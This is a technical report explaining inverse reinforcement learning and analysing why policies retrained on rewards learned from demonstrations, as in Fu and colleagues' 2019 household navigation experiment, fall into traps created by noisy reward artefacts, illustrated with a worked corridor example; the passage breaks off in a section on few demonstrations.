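# Rewards learned from demonstrations: why they are noisy and why retraining on them gets stuck

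## Inferring a reward from demonstrations and training a policy on it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from an expert doing a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, which scores each thing the system might do, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. IRL instead looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour makes sense. The engineer can then train an ordinary reinforcement learner on that reward, often in a place the expert never visited.

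Training a policy on an inferred reward can be unreliable. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) inferred rewards for robots in simulated houses, then trained new policies on them. The inferred rewards looked noisy and contained small artefacts. The researchers suspected that a learner that explores too little settles on these artefacts and never finds the large reward at the real goal.

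### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor with five cells, numbered from left to right, and a bowl of fruit is in cell 5. The state, s, is the cell the robot occupies. The action, a, is a step left or right. A step left from cell 1 leaves the robot where it is. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward, r, is a number attached to each move. It is 10 for the step into cell 5, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move.

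We multiply a reward by a discount γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from cell 1 to the bowl gets its reward of 10 on the fourth move, three steps after the first, so the reward is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 at the start. A trajectory τ is one sequence of states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it.

The optimal value function V*(s) is the best expected return available from state s. Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. When moves are predictable, Q*(s, a) = r + γV*(s'), where s' is the next state, and V*(s) is the larger of the two Q* values in that cell. This recursion is the Bellman equation. The advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), compares the action's return with the best action's, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the rest.

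| Cell | V* | Q*, step right | Q*, step left | Advantage, step right | Advantage, step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 6.56 | 0 | −1.54 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 7.29 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 8.10 | 0 | −1.90 |

Anyone with a map of the corridor can compute this table without moving the robot, by starting from a guess and applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. Q-iteration does this for Q*. It is the standard example of an exact solver, a method that finds the best policy from known dynamics without exploring. The computation grows quickly with the number of states. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the number of operations in one sweep is on the order of the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

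### Why infer a reward at all

A simpler approach is behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and trains a policy to output the expert's action in each state. In the corridor, the policy learns "step right", which works until someone moves the bowl to cell 1. The rule "10 for reaching the bowl" still holds after the move. Fu and colleagues make the same point with the command "go to the fruit bowl". A fruit bowl detector is a valid reward in any house, even though the turns and steps needed to reach the bowl differ between houses. The reward also stays valid when the dynamics change, for example with a robot that has a different turning circle, where the old motor commands may no longer work.

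Another reason to infer a reward is that a learner can keep improving against it and may outperform the expert. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cloned policy, by contrast, depends on the quantity and quality of its demonstrations. Economists have wanted something similar for decades, inferring preferences from observed choices to predict how people would behave under an untried government policy, such as a much lower car tax in Denmark. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported a 16–24% improvement in route quality.

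Writing the reward by hand is easy for chess but not for most physical tasks. Gleave and Toyer (2022) observe in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even inserting a peg using camera images needs a non-trivial reward function.

However, a learned reward is useful only after a policy has been trained on it, while a cloned policy is ready to run. Fu and colleagues concede that cloning may be better where time or safety rules out further training in the new environment.

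### The maximum-entropy model and its gradient

Many different rewards fit the same demonstrations, so an IRL method needs a rule for choosing among them. The most popular family of methods descends from a 2008 paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that the expert produces a trajectory with probability

p(τ) ∝ exp r(τ),

where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. Two trajectories with equal totals are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The expert can therefore make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rare. Fitting the reward means adjusting its parameters θ until the recorded demonstrations are as probable as possible.

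To see what the adjustment does, write the probability out in full as p(τ) = exp r(τ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp r over all possible trajectories. The log-probability of a demonstration is then r(τ) − log Z. The gradient of the first term, averaged over the demonstrations, is the average gradient of the reward along the expert's trajectories. The gradient of log Z works out as the same average taken over trajectories drawn from the model itself, that is, from a learner acting on the current reward. Grouping both averages by state and action gives

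∇θ log-likelihood = Σ (ρE(s, a) − ρL(s, a)) ∇θ rθ(s, a),

with the sum over all states and actions. Here ρE is the expert's occupancy, meaning how often the expert visits each state and action, and ρL is the learner's. (With a discount, later visits count for less; Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the exact definition, (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).) In words: raise the reward where the expert goes more often than the learner, lower it where the learner goes more often, and stop when the two match.

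Suppose each cell in the corridor has its own adjustable reward, starting at zero, and each episode lasts four moves with no discounting. The expert walks straight to the bowl and occupies each cell once. With all rewards at zero, the sixteen possible sequences of four moves are equally likely, so the learner's expected visits to cells 1 to 5 are 2.75, 1.38, 0.63, 0.19 and 0.06. The first update therefore changes the five rewards in proportion to −1.75, −0.38, +0.38, +0.81 and +0.94. The bowl's cell gains the most, but cells 3 and 4 also gain, even though they are empty. Later updates may or may not undo this, because they depend only on the difference between the expert's and the learner's visits, and the formula has no term that favors simpler rewards.

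An older justification for matching visits assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state and action. A policy whose expected feature totals equal the expert's is then guaranteed to earn the expert's true return, whatever the weights are. Gleave and Toyer note that this argument no longer holds once a neural network replaces the weighted sum. That leaves only maximum likelihood, which they say still appears to work well in practice.

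When moves have random outcomes, the formula for p(τ) needs a correction, because an entropy bonus over whole trajectories favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. Maximum causal entropy IRL corrects this by counting only the randomness in the expert's choice of action. Its policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q and V are "soft" versions of the functions above, V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over the actions, and the exponent is a soft advantage. In a deterministic world like the corridor, the two models are the same.

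Each reward update requires the learner's occupancy, which means solving a new reinforcement-learning problem. Fu and colleagues kept this tractable by training on gridded houses with known maps, where Q-iteration solves the problem exactly.

### Adversarial imitation

When there is no map of the environment, adversarial imitation runs the same contest on samples. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's states and actions from the learner's, while the learner trains to be mistaken for the expert, using the discriminator's output as its reward. The best-known versions are GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) and AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning). AIRL fixes the discriminator's form as D = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)), where π is the learner's current policy and f is learned. If the learner becomes indistinguishable from the expert,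 the best D is one half everywhere, so f = log π. The formula for the soft policy makes log π the soft advantage, and Yu and colleagues accordingly describe f as recovering the optimal advantage function, from which a reward may be extracted. GAIL does not fix the discriminator's form this way, and Fu and colleagues argue that its discriminator does not correspond to the true reward, even though GAIL and IRL are equivalent on the training environments.

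### Potential-based shaping

Rewards that agree on the best policy can still differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. The corridor reward is hard to learn from because it is zero until the last step. Adding a bonus for progress, say 3 for every step to the right, rewards the robot sooner but changes the best policy. From cell 4, the robot can finish for 10 + 3 = 13, or shuttle between cells 4 and 3 forever and collect about 14.2.

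Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" in hand-made bonuses to their having the wrong form, and gave the form that is safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward by

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), then γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Each positive term cancels against the negative term of the next step. Only the two ends survive, and the new return is

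G' = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The policy does not affect the starting state s₀. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero if the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, and it is zero if the episode ends in a final state with zero potential. In both cases every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, and an agent gains nothing by going in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added term may change the optimal policy in some environment unless one assumes more about the dynamics. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, later showed that this remains true for a much smaller set of possible dynamics.

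A time limit can leave the cancellation incomplete. The household experiments use a discount of 0.99 and episodes of at most 30 steps, so γⁿ is still about 0.74 at the cut-off, and the robot's position at that point can affect its score. The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed throughout training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) contrasts this condition with modern systems, in which the guidance changes during training.

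One potential is special. Set Φ = V*, and the shaped reward becomes r + γV*(s') − V*(s). When moves are deterministic, r + γV*(s') is exactly Q*(s, a), so

r'(s, a, s') = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a).

The reward now equals the advantage. In the corridor, each step to the right earns 0 and each step to the left earns the negative number in the last column of the table. A robot that compares its two immediate rewards and takes the larger one acts optimally from any cell, even if it has never seen the bowl. When outcomes are random, the reward equals the advantage only on average, and single steps are noisy. But computing V* requires solving the task first. Fu and colleagues used this potential in some of their runs to show how hard the learning problem is even with a good reward, and they acknowledged that computing it requires knowledge of the dynamics.

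Demonstrations cannot show which of these rewards the expert had. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that shaping lowers the soft Q of every action in a state by the same Φ(s). The action probabilities do not change, so an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model behaves identically under the sparse corridor reward and the shaped one. But a new learner would find one of them far easier to learn from than the other.

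### Learning the reward, then re-optimising it

The procedure has two stages. The engineer first fits a reward to the demonstrations, using an exact solver or an adversarial learner. In the second stage, called re-optimisation or retraining, the engineer freezes that reward and trains a freshly initialised policy on it. The solver often changes between the stages. Fu and colleagues used Q-iteration to learn the reward, then tried a deep Q-network (DQN) for retraining. A DQN is a neural network that estimates Q* by trial and error and needs no map.

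Such an agent can learn only from rewards it has reached. The standard convergence guarantee for Q-learning, the method behind DQN, requires trying every action in every state infinitely often. Training runs are finite, and the usual exploration method, epsilon-greedy, mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. A robot moving at random in the corridor has a one in sixteen chance of reaching the bowl in four moves. In a house the chance is far lower, and any small rewards near the starting point shape the policy in the meantime.

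Suppose the learned reward for the corridor contains an artefact, a feature that reflects the data or the fitting and has nothing to do with the task. In this case, it is a small bonus for each step into the left wall. If the bonus is 0.2, pushing at the wall forever is worth 2, while fetching the fruit is worth 7.29. A robot that settles at the wall is in a trap, and an exact solver with the same reward would find the policy of walking to the bowl. If the bonus is 1, pushing at the wall is worth 10 and is the best behaviour from cell 1 under the learned reward, so it is a wrong optimum that exploration cannot correct.

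## The household navigation experiment that exposed the problem

Fu and colleagues presented language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL) at ICLR 2019, a machine-learning conference. The method turns a command in everyday language, such as "move the pan to the living room", into a reward function. Their main claim was that rewards transfer to unfamiliar houses better than policies do. The paper covers the trouble with retraining in one small table, a paragraph of the results and a few pictures in an appendix.

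### Tasks and demonstrations

The houses came from SUNCG, a large repository of 3D indoor scenes. The researchers divided each house into a grid. A state consists of the robot's tile, the direction it faces and, if the task involves moving an object, the object's location. The robot can step forward, turn left, turn right or interact, which picks up an object within one metre or puts down the one it is holding. Each task has only one movable object with two possible locations, which keeps the number of states small enough for an exact solver.

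The reward function takes the command and four small images as input, rather than the state. There is one image for each compass direction, and every pixel carries a label such as "bed" instead of a colour. Two spots that look the same therefore get the same reward, even if they are in different houses.

The experiment used 1,413 tasks across 76 house layouts and 14 objects. Of these, 697 were navigation tasks ("go to X") and 716 were pick-and-place tasks ("move X to Y"). The commands never included directions such as "turn left at the hallway", so that the robot had to do its own planning. Fu and colleagues trained on 1,004 of the tasks and held back 236 in the training houses and 173 in houses not used in training.

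The true reward was 10 for completing the task within 30 steps. The researchers computed the optimal policy for this reward and sampled ten demonstrations per task from it. No person steered the robot, so human error cannot explain the noise in the learned rewards.

### The algorithm

A neural network computes the reward. One part turns the command into a list of 32 numbers, another turns the images into a second list of 32, and the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry before a final layer produces the reward. Training starts from an untrained network and repeats four steps:

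1. Pick a training task at random, with its demonstrations and its command.
2. Run Q-iteration on the map of the house to find the best policy under the current reward.
3. Follow that policy forward through the map, step by step, to compute its occupancy ρL.
4. Update the network's parameters θ in the direction Σ (ρE − ρL) ∇θ rθ, the maximum-entropy gradient, where ρE is the occupancy of the demonstrations.

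The second and third steps require a map, but using the finished reward requires only the command and the robot's view. All the tasks share one network, so it has to learn what a fruit bowl looks like instead of memorising where a particular bowl is.

In the design trials, the chosen network succeeded on 67.3% of training tasks. It used global max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response to each visual feature anywhere in an image. Replacing the pooling with a fully connected layer lowered the success rate to 53.1%.

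### Success rates with an exact solver

The researchers first tested each learned reward by running Q-iteration on it. They compared LC-RL with two adversarial methods and with a regressed reward, a network fitted directly to the true reward values. The regressed reward served as an upper bound, since a real user would not have those values. The researchers also trained a cloned policy on the exact optimal action probabilities. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs, with the percentages for navigation and pick-and-place in brackets.

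| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3 (61.6 / 20.7) | 19.6 (29.4 / 10.1) | 8.5 (17.2 / 0.0) |
| AGILE | 18.0 (40.9 / 0.0) | 16.8 (34.1 / 0.0) | 15.1 (30.6 / 0.0) |
| GAIL-Exact | 66.9 (73.5 / 59.4) | 49.8 (50.4 / 49.1) | 28.3 (35.4 / 23.5) |
| LC-RL (the IRL reward) | 66.9 (69.7 / 63.8) | 51.9 (47.8 / 56.7) | 36.4 (39.4 / 32.1) |
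| Regressed reward | 86.1 (85.0 / 87.0) | 74.1 (67.0 / 82.5) | 65.7 (62.3 / 70.6) |

Q-iteration does not explore, so when it fails with the IRL reward, the problem is the reward. These failures are the wrong optima described earlier. Sometimes the network confused one object or room with another. It also often rewarded the robot for reaching the destination while still holding the object. Fu and colleagues blame this error for lower scores on pick-and-place, although on new tasks in familiar houses the IRL reward did better on pick-and-place (56.7%) than on navigation (47.8%). Some commands were ambiguous, as in a house with two beds, and the robot had no way to ask which one was meant.

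The cloned policy had to learn to map a short command to a route through a particular house, and it did badly even on its training tasks. On new houses it scored 8.5%, compared with 36.4% for the IRL reward. This comparison is the main evidence for learning rewards instead of policies.

### The adversarial comparisons

AGILE was the weakest of the reward-learning methods in this experiment, despite a strong record elsewhere. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a way to learn from examples of finished tasks, without the steps that led to them. Its discriminator estimates the probability that a state satisfies an instruction, and the learner receives a reward of 1 if that probability is above one half and 0 otherwise.

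This becomes a problem as the learner improves, because more of its states satisfy the instruction but still count as failures in the discriminator's training data. AGILE's remedy is to rank the learner's states by the discriminator's score, discard the highest-scoring ones and keep only a share ρ as negative examples. Bahdanau and colleagues got their best results with ρ at 25%, and Fu and colleagues used the same value.

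AGILE had reached 99.5% success in a small grid world of coloured blocks, but it completed no pick-and-place tasks in the houses. Fu and colleagues attributed this to using DQN, instead of an exact solver, while learning the reward. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a branching tree to illustrate why this could cause trouble. Each reward update can place a spurious +1 on a random leaf, and the learner may have to search all the leaves, whose number grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

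But the two studies also differed in learning algorithm and amount of data. The original AGILE used A3C and needed more than 100,000 examples for its best performance. With 8,000 examples, it reached 60%. The household navigation experiment had about 10,000 demonstrations, ten for each of its 1,004 training tasks.

In the block world, A3C learned faster from AGILE's reward than from the true one, which complicates the case against imperfect rewards. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easy to obtain at first and becomes sparser as the discriminator improves, so the learner progresses naturally from easy to hard. A reward that is too easy to obtain can evidently help exploration if it becomes harder to obtain as the learner improves, which a frozen reward cannot do.

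To make the comparison fairer, Fu and colleagues ran GAIL with Q-iteration as its solver and called this version GAIL-Exact. It tied with LC-RL on training tasks, came within about two points on new tasks and fell eight points behind in new houses. The eight-point gap is probably a little too large because, judging from the published totals for new houses, navigation made up about 59% of the tasks for LC-RL but only 40% for GAIL-Exact. With the same mix for both, the gap is about six points, or roughly ten tasks out of 173. Fu and colleagues do not report the spread across the three runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable even this difference is.

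They also did not retrain a DQN on the GAIL-Exact reward, so the experiment cannot show whether GAIL's artefacts do more or less harm than IRL's. Researchers continued to use adversarial training for this kind of problem. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2020) developed an adversarial method for Room-2-Room, another set of visual navigation tasks with written instructions, and reported that it outperformed several baselines by a large margin.

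### Retraining with DQN

A robot in an unmapped house cannot run Q-iteration, so Fu and colleagues froze the IRL reward and the regressed reward and trained a DQN on each. The DQN received the full state, which consists of the robot's position, its orientation and whether it was holding an object. It did not have to interpret images, so a failure to do so cannot explain its results.

The researchers found that epsilon-greedy exploration was not enough, because a robot moving at random is very unlikely to earn a reward on these tasks. They therefore also ran a version with potential-based shaping, using the optimal value function as the potential.

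| Reward | Method of finding a policy | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | Q-iteration | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| IRL | DQN, shaped | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| IRL | DQN, unshaped | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Regressed | Q-iteration | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| Regressed | DQN, shaped | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |
| Regressed | DQN, unshaped | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

Without shaping, the IRL reward scores 8.0% in new houses, slightly below the cloned policy, which scores 8.5% and needs no further training. Shaping raises the score to 14.9% but requires mapping the house first, and with a map, Q-iteration could reach 36.4%.

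### Weak exploration and noisy rewards

It is tempting to read the fall from 36.4% to 8.0% as the damage done by artefacts. The regressed reward rules this out. It has much less noise, and an exact solver completes 65.7% of tasks with it, yet an unshaped DQN completes only 9.2%. On 173 tasks, the difference between 8.0% and 9.2% is about two tasks. Weak exploration is therefore enough to produce the failure without any help from noise. Both rewards leave DQN near a floor of about 8%, and at the floor there is no room for artefacts to make a visible difference. (The tasks that DQN does complete may simply be those with a goal close to the start, though the researchers do not break the results down by distance.)

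The shaped runs are more informative about noise, because shaping removes much of the exploration problem for the regressed reward. In new houses, a shaped DQN scores 88% as high as the exact solver with the regressed reward (57.5 out of 65.7) and 41% as high with the IRL reward (14.9 out of 36.4). Dividing by the exact-solver score roughly adjusts for the IRL reward having more wrong optima. The relative gap is wider on new tasks in familiar houses (79% against 27%) and on training tasks (64% against 19%).

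So something about the IRL reward besides its wrong optima makes it harder for DQN to use, but we can't tell from these figures what it is. The two rewards may differ in overall scale as well as in noise. Fu and colleagues also don't report how long they trained each DQN or how they set its exploration rate, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

### The researchers' explanation

Fu and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. First, if the goal carries a large reward, small variations in the reward elsewhere may not change the optimal policy's route, so fitting the reward does little to remove them. Second, a new learner may settle on these variations without ever reaching the goal. Fu and colleagues call the result "local minima", which this report calls traps.

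The evidence for this is a handful of plots. For two tasks, "go to fruit bowl" and "move pan to living room", plots show the rewards from IRL, GAIL and regression side by side. The IRL and GAIL rewards look speckled, and the regressed reward looks cleaner. A third example shows the IRL reward for carrying a fruit bowl to the bathroom. On the project's web page, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues point out one artefact in this plot, a patch of higher reward around the bowl's original position.

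The patch of reward by the bowl is weak evidence against the reward, since the robot has to go there before it can carry the bowl anywhere. The patch could guide a learner through the first half of the task. It would do harm only if the robot stayed there to collect more reward, or came back after moving the bowl. Checking for this requires looking at what the DQN did, not just at a plot of the reward, and the paper doesn't record where the failed robots ended up.

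The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it as a belief ("one explanation") and did not test it. A direct test would be to remove the artefacts from an IRL reward, leave the goal unchanged and retrain the DQN. Another would be to add similar speckles to the regressed reward and see whether the score falls. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues later studied failed retraining directly in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), but for rewards learned from preferences instead of demonstrations.

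### An ambiguity in the shaping result

The shaped runs, which are the only ones that bear on noise, are also ambiguous. Fu and colleagues describe their potential as "the optimal value function" without saying which reward it is optimal for. It could be the learned reward that the DQN was training on, or the true reward. The choice makes little difference for the regressed reward, which is very similar to the true one, but for the IRL reward it determines whether the artefacts were still a plausible obstacle.

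The difference is easy to calculate in the corridor from the previous section. Suppose IRL has learned a reward of 20 for the bowl, instead of the true 10, and a spurious reward of 1 for each push against the left wall. With γ = 0.9, walking from cell 1 to the bowl is worth 14.58 under the learned reward and pushing at the wall forever is worth 10, so the wall is a trap. The table shows the reward for each move with no shaping and with each of the two potentials.

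| Move | No shaping | Potential from the learned reward | Potential from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push at the wall | 1 | −0.46 | +0.27 |
| Step right from cell 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step into the bowl's cell | 20 | 0 | 10 |

With the potential from the learned reward, the robot gets an immediate penalty of 0.46 for pushing at the wall. This removes the trap, because the robot can tell that stepping right is better without ever seeing the bowl. With the potential from the true reward, pushing at the wall still gives an immediate reward while walking gives none until the last step, so the robot faces the same trap with smaller numbers.

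This holds generally when moves are predictable. Write rL for the learned reward, rT for the true one, and V*T and A*T for the true reward's optimal value function and advantage. Then

rL + γV*T(s') − V*T(s) = A*T(s, a) + (rL − rT).

Shaping the learned reward with the true value function turns the true part of the reward into step-by-step guidance but leaves the error, rL − rT, unchanged. Using the learned reward's own value function instead turns the whole learned reward, including its artefacts, into the learned reward's advantage.

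So if Fu and colleagues used the true reward, their explanation fits the shaped score, but it would also mean that the artefacts had quite a strong effect. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a shaped reward makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential. The DQN would in effect have started with an accurate estimate of how good each position was for the real task, and training on the IRL reward would still have left it failing 85% of the time in new houses. This describes a DQN only approximately, because its initial values come from a neural network and can't be set freely for each state.

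If the potential came from the learned reward, the best action in every state would earn zero and every other action would earn less. Distance from the goal should then no longer matter, so the low score would need a different explanation. A DQN that learned these immediate rewards would match Q-iteration's 36.4%, but the actual DQN reached 14.9%.

The initial Q-values are one possible cause. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same potential in a plain 25-by-25 grid with no artefacts. Q-learning converged quickly when all its initial values were zero, but failed to converge within 100,000 training steps when they were all 1 or all −1. With initial values of 1, every untried action looks better than an optimal action that the agent has learned is worth zero, so the agent keeps trying the others.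 With initial values of −1, a poor action tried early can look better than an optimal one not yet tried, so the agent repeats it.

Whether a starting value is high or low depends on the size of the rewards. An IRL reward need not have the same scale as the true reward, so the same untrained network could be a good starting point for the regressed reward and a bad one for the IRL reward. That would produce a gap between them even if neither were noisy.

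The 30-step limit could also have affected the results. Müller and Kudenko note that the potential must be zero where an episode is cut off, or shaping may change the best policy. Following this rule subtracts the whole potential on the last step. Fu and colleagues do not explain how they handled the cut-off. If they followed this rule, the DQN in the houses would have received large penalties at moments it could not predict, because its inputs did not include the time step. The penalties would affect both rewards, and would explain the gap only if the IRL reward's values were larger or more uneven.

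Noise in the reward might still cause the problem by making the values hard to approximate, even though the robot no longer has to find a distant goal. In a speckled reward, the gap between the best action and the next best can be tiny and can change from tile to tile, so a neural network that estimates these gaps with small errors will often choose wrongly.

The paper's wording slightly suggests that the potential was computed from the learned reward. Fu and colleagues mention the dynamics but not the true reward when they describe what computing the potential requires, and elsewhere they point out that using the true reward is impossible in practice. Their appendix also plots the value function of an IRL reward, so they had such functions available. This is weak evidence, and the project's web page does not discuss shaping. But if this reading is right, their explanation fits least well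 with the one result that seems to isolate noise.

Repeating the shaped runs with each potential in turn would settle the matter. The original houses come from SUNCG, a dataset that has been the subject of a lawsuit. Planner 5D sued Princeton University and Facebook, alleging that researchers had collected its data and posted them publicly as SUNCG, The Daily Princetonian reported in *planner 5d files lawsuit against university* (2019). Princeton called the complaint legally deficient and moved to dismiss it.

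## How noise and spurious structure enter a learned reward

Fu and colleagues attributed part of their retraining failure to artefacts but did not trace where the artefacts came from. Human error and rough sampling cannot explain them, because a computer generated the demonstrations and an exact solver fitted the reward. Noise can enter a learned reward in several other ways. Some affect every method that infers rewards from behaviour, and others arise from adversarial training or the use of camera images.

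### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Even unlimited demonstrations leave the reward partly undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* works out how much ambiguity remains in a single environment with known dynamics.

| What the engineer observes | What stays open |
|---|---|
| An optimal expert's choices in every state | Any reward with the same best actions |
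| A maximum-entropy expert's choices in every state | Potential-based shaping, and the division of an action's reward among its random outcomes |
| Trajectories of an optimal expert | Any reward with the same best actions along the expert's routes, and almost anything elsewhere |
| Trajectories of a maximum-entropy expert | The same as for its choices in every state, plus anything in places that nobody can reach |

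A perfect expert reveals less about the reward than one who makes mistakes. Under the maximum-entropy model, worse mistakes are rarer, so their frequencies show how much worse one action is than another. An optimal expert shows only which actions are best, so more rewards fit its behavior. For any value function Ψ, a reward fits if the average of r + γΨ(s') equals Ψ(s) for the best actions and is lower for all others. The IRL algorithms that Ng and Russell published in 2000 assume an optimal expert, so they have to choose from this larger set of rewards.

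In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) work with the feasible reward set, which is the set of all rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal. This set always includes useless rewards, such as one that gives every action in every state the same amount. All behaviour is optimal under this constant reward, including the expert's, so a solver that looks only for a member of the set may return it.

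The ambiguity that remains with a maximum-entropy expert is narrower, but it has room for a trap. Shaping the corridor reward with the potential V* turned it into step-by-step guidance. Shaping it with −V* does the opposite:

| Move | True reward | Shaped with −V* |
|---|---|---|
| Step right from cell 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Step into the bowl's cell | 10 | 20 |
| Push at the wall in cell 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
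| Step left from cell 2 | 0 | 1.54 |
| Step left from cell 3 | 0 | 1.71 |
| Step left from cell 4 | 0 | 1.90 |

As with any shaping, no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two rewards. But under the shaped reward, a new learner gets an immediate reward for every step away from the bowl and nothing for steps towards it until the last one. It can therefore get stuck pushing at the wall, which is worth 7.29 if it continues forever, even though walking to the bowl is worth 14.58.

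This kind of ambiguity cannot produce a wrong optimum in the original environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that if the expert really follows the maximum-entropy model, any reward that fits the expert's behaviour perfectly ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. An exact solver would then do equally well with either reward.

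The engineer can reduce the ambiguity by making the reward depend only on the state, as Fu and colleagues did by computing it from the robot's view. This excludes the shaped reward in the table, which differs between left and right in the same cell. Kang shows that behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to an added constant if and only if every non-constant potential gives a shaping term that depends on more than the current state.

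A chessboard shows how the condition can fail. Suppose a robot moves forever on black and white tiles, always to a neighbouring tile of the other colour. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −1 on white tiles and 0 on black ones, shaping adds 1 on every white tile and −0.9 on every black tile, whichever way the robot goes next. A plot of this reward would look speckled, like the 2019 plots, but the speckles would not affect any decision on that floor. If the same reward is used in a room where a robot that pushes against a wall stays on its tile, each push from a white tile earns 1, and pushing forever earns a discounted total of 10.

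In the simulated houses, a robot that walked into a wall presumably stayed where it was. If so, a chessboard-patterned reward would not have fitted the demonstrations, and the speckles in the 2019 plots probably had another cause.

The ambiguity is worse if the reward can also depend on where a move ends. The demonstrations then contain no information about moves that are impossible in the expert's environment, such as a jump from cell 1 to cell 3. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, such a reward can take any average value and still fit the expert perfectly. The proof does not apply to rewards that ignore where a move ends.

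Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the payoff of one action in every state. In a classic model of bus maintenance, Kang explains, that action is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model. The expert's behaviour and the dynamics then determine all the other rewards. For an agent moving around a house, it is harder to find an action whose payoff is known in every room.

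### Places without data

The maximum-entropy update depends on ρE − ρL, which is zero in states that neither the expert nor the learner visits. If the reward is stored as a table, the entries for those states keep the values they had before training.

Suppose the corridor has a cupboard next to cell 1 that the expert never enters. The reward table starts with small random numbers, and each move that ends in the cupboard happens to earn 0.3. Staying there forever is worth 3, and fetching the fruit from the bowl is worth 7.29, so an exact solver sends the learner to the bowl. Since the learner never enters the cupboard either, the updates leave the 0.3 unchanged. If the number had been 0.9, staying in the cupboard would have been worth 9, so the solver would have sent the learner there, and the updates would have lowered the number until the bowl was worth more.

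Fitting with an exact solver therefore removes errors large enough to be wrong optima but can leave smaller ones, which could trap a learner that explores too little. This supports the first half of Fu and colleagues' explanation, that the fitting does little to remove small variations away from the optimal route. A learner that follows the maximum-entropy model exactly would enter the cupboard only occasionally, so the error would shrink slowly.

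The trajectories of an optimal expert restrict the rewards in unvisited places only by requiring that the expert had nothing to gain by going there. The learned reward can therefore give an unvisited room a large spurious reward, provided the moves into the room carry a large enough penalty to explain why the expert stayed out. A new policy that starts inside the room can collect the reward without incurring the penalty.

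With a neural network, the learned reward changes even in places without data, because each update changes parameters that all places share. Raising the reward in one kitchen also changes it in any view that produces similar features, including views that neither the expert nor the learner ever had. A learned reward can work in a new house only because of this, but the data provide no check on the result. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* warns that if the reachable states in the new environment are very different, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning the kind of function it tends to fit.

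### Few demonstrations

Demonstrations can also be misleading in places the expert does visit. Suppose the expert comes to a fork where corridors A and B have the same true reward, and takes each half the time. The engineer records ten demonstrations.

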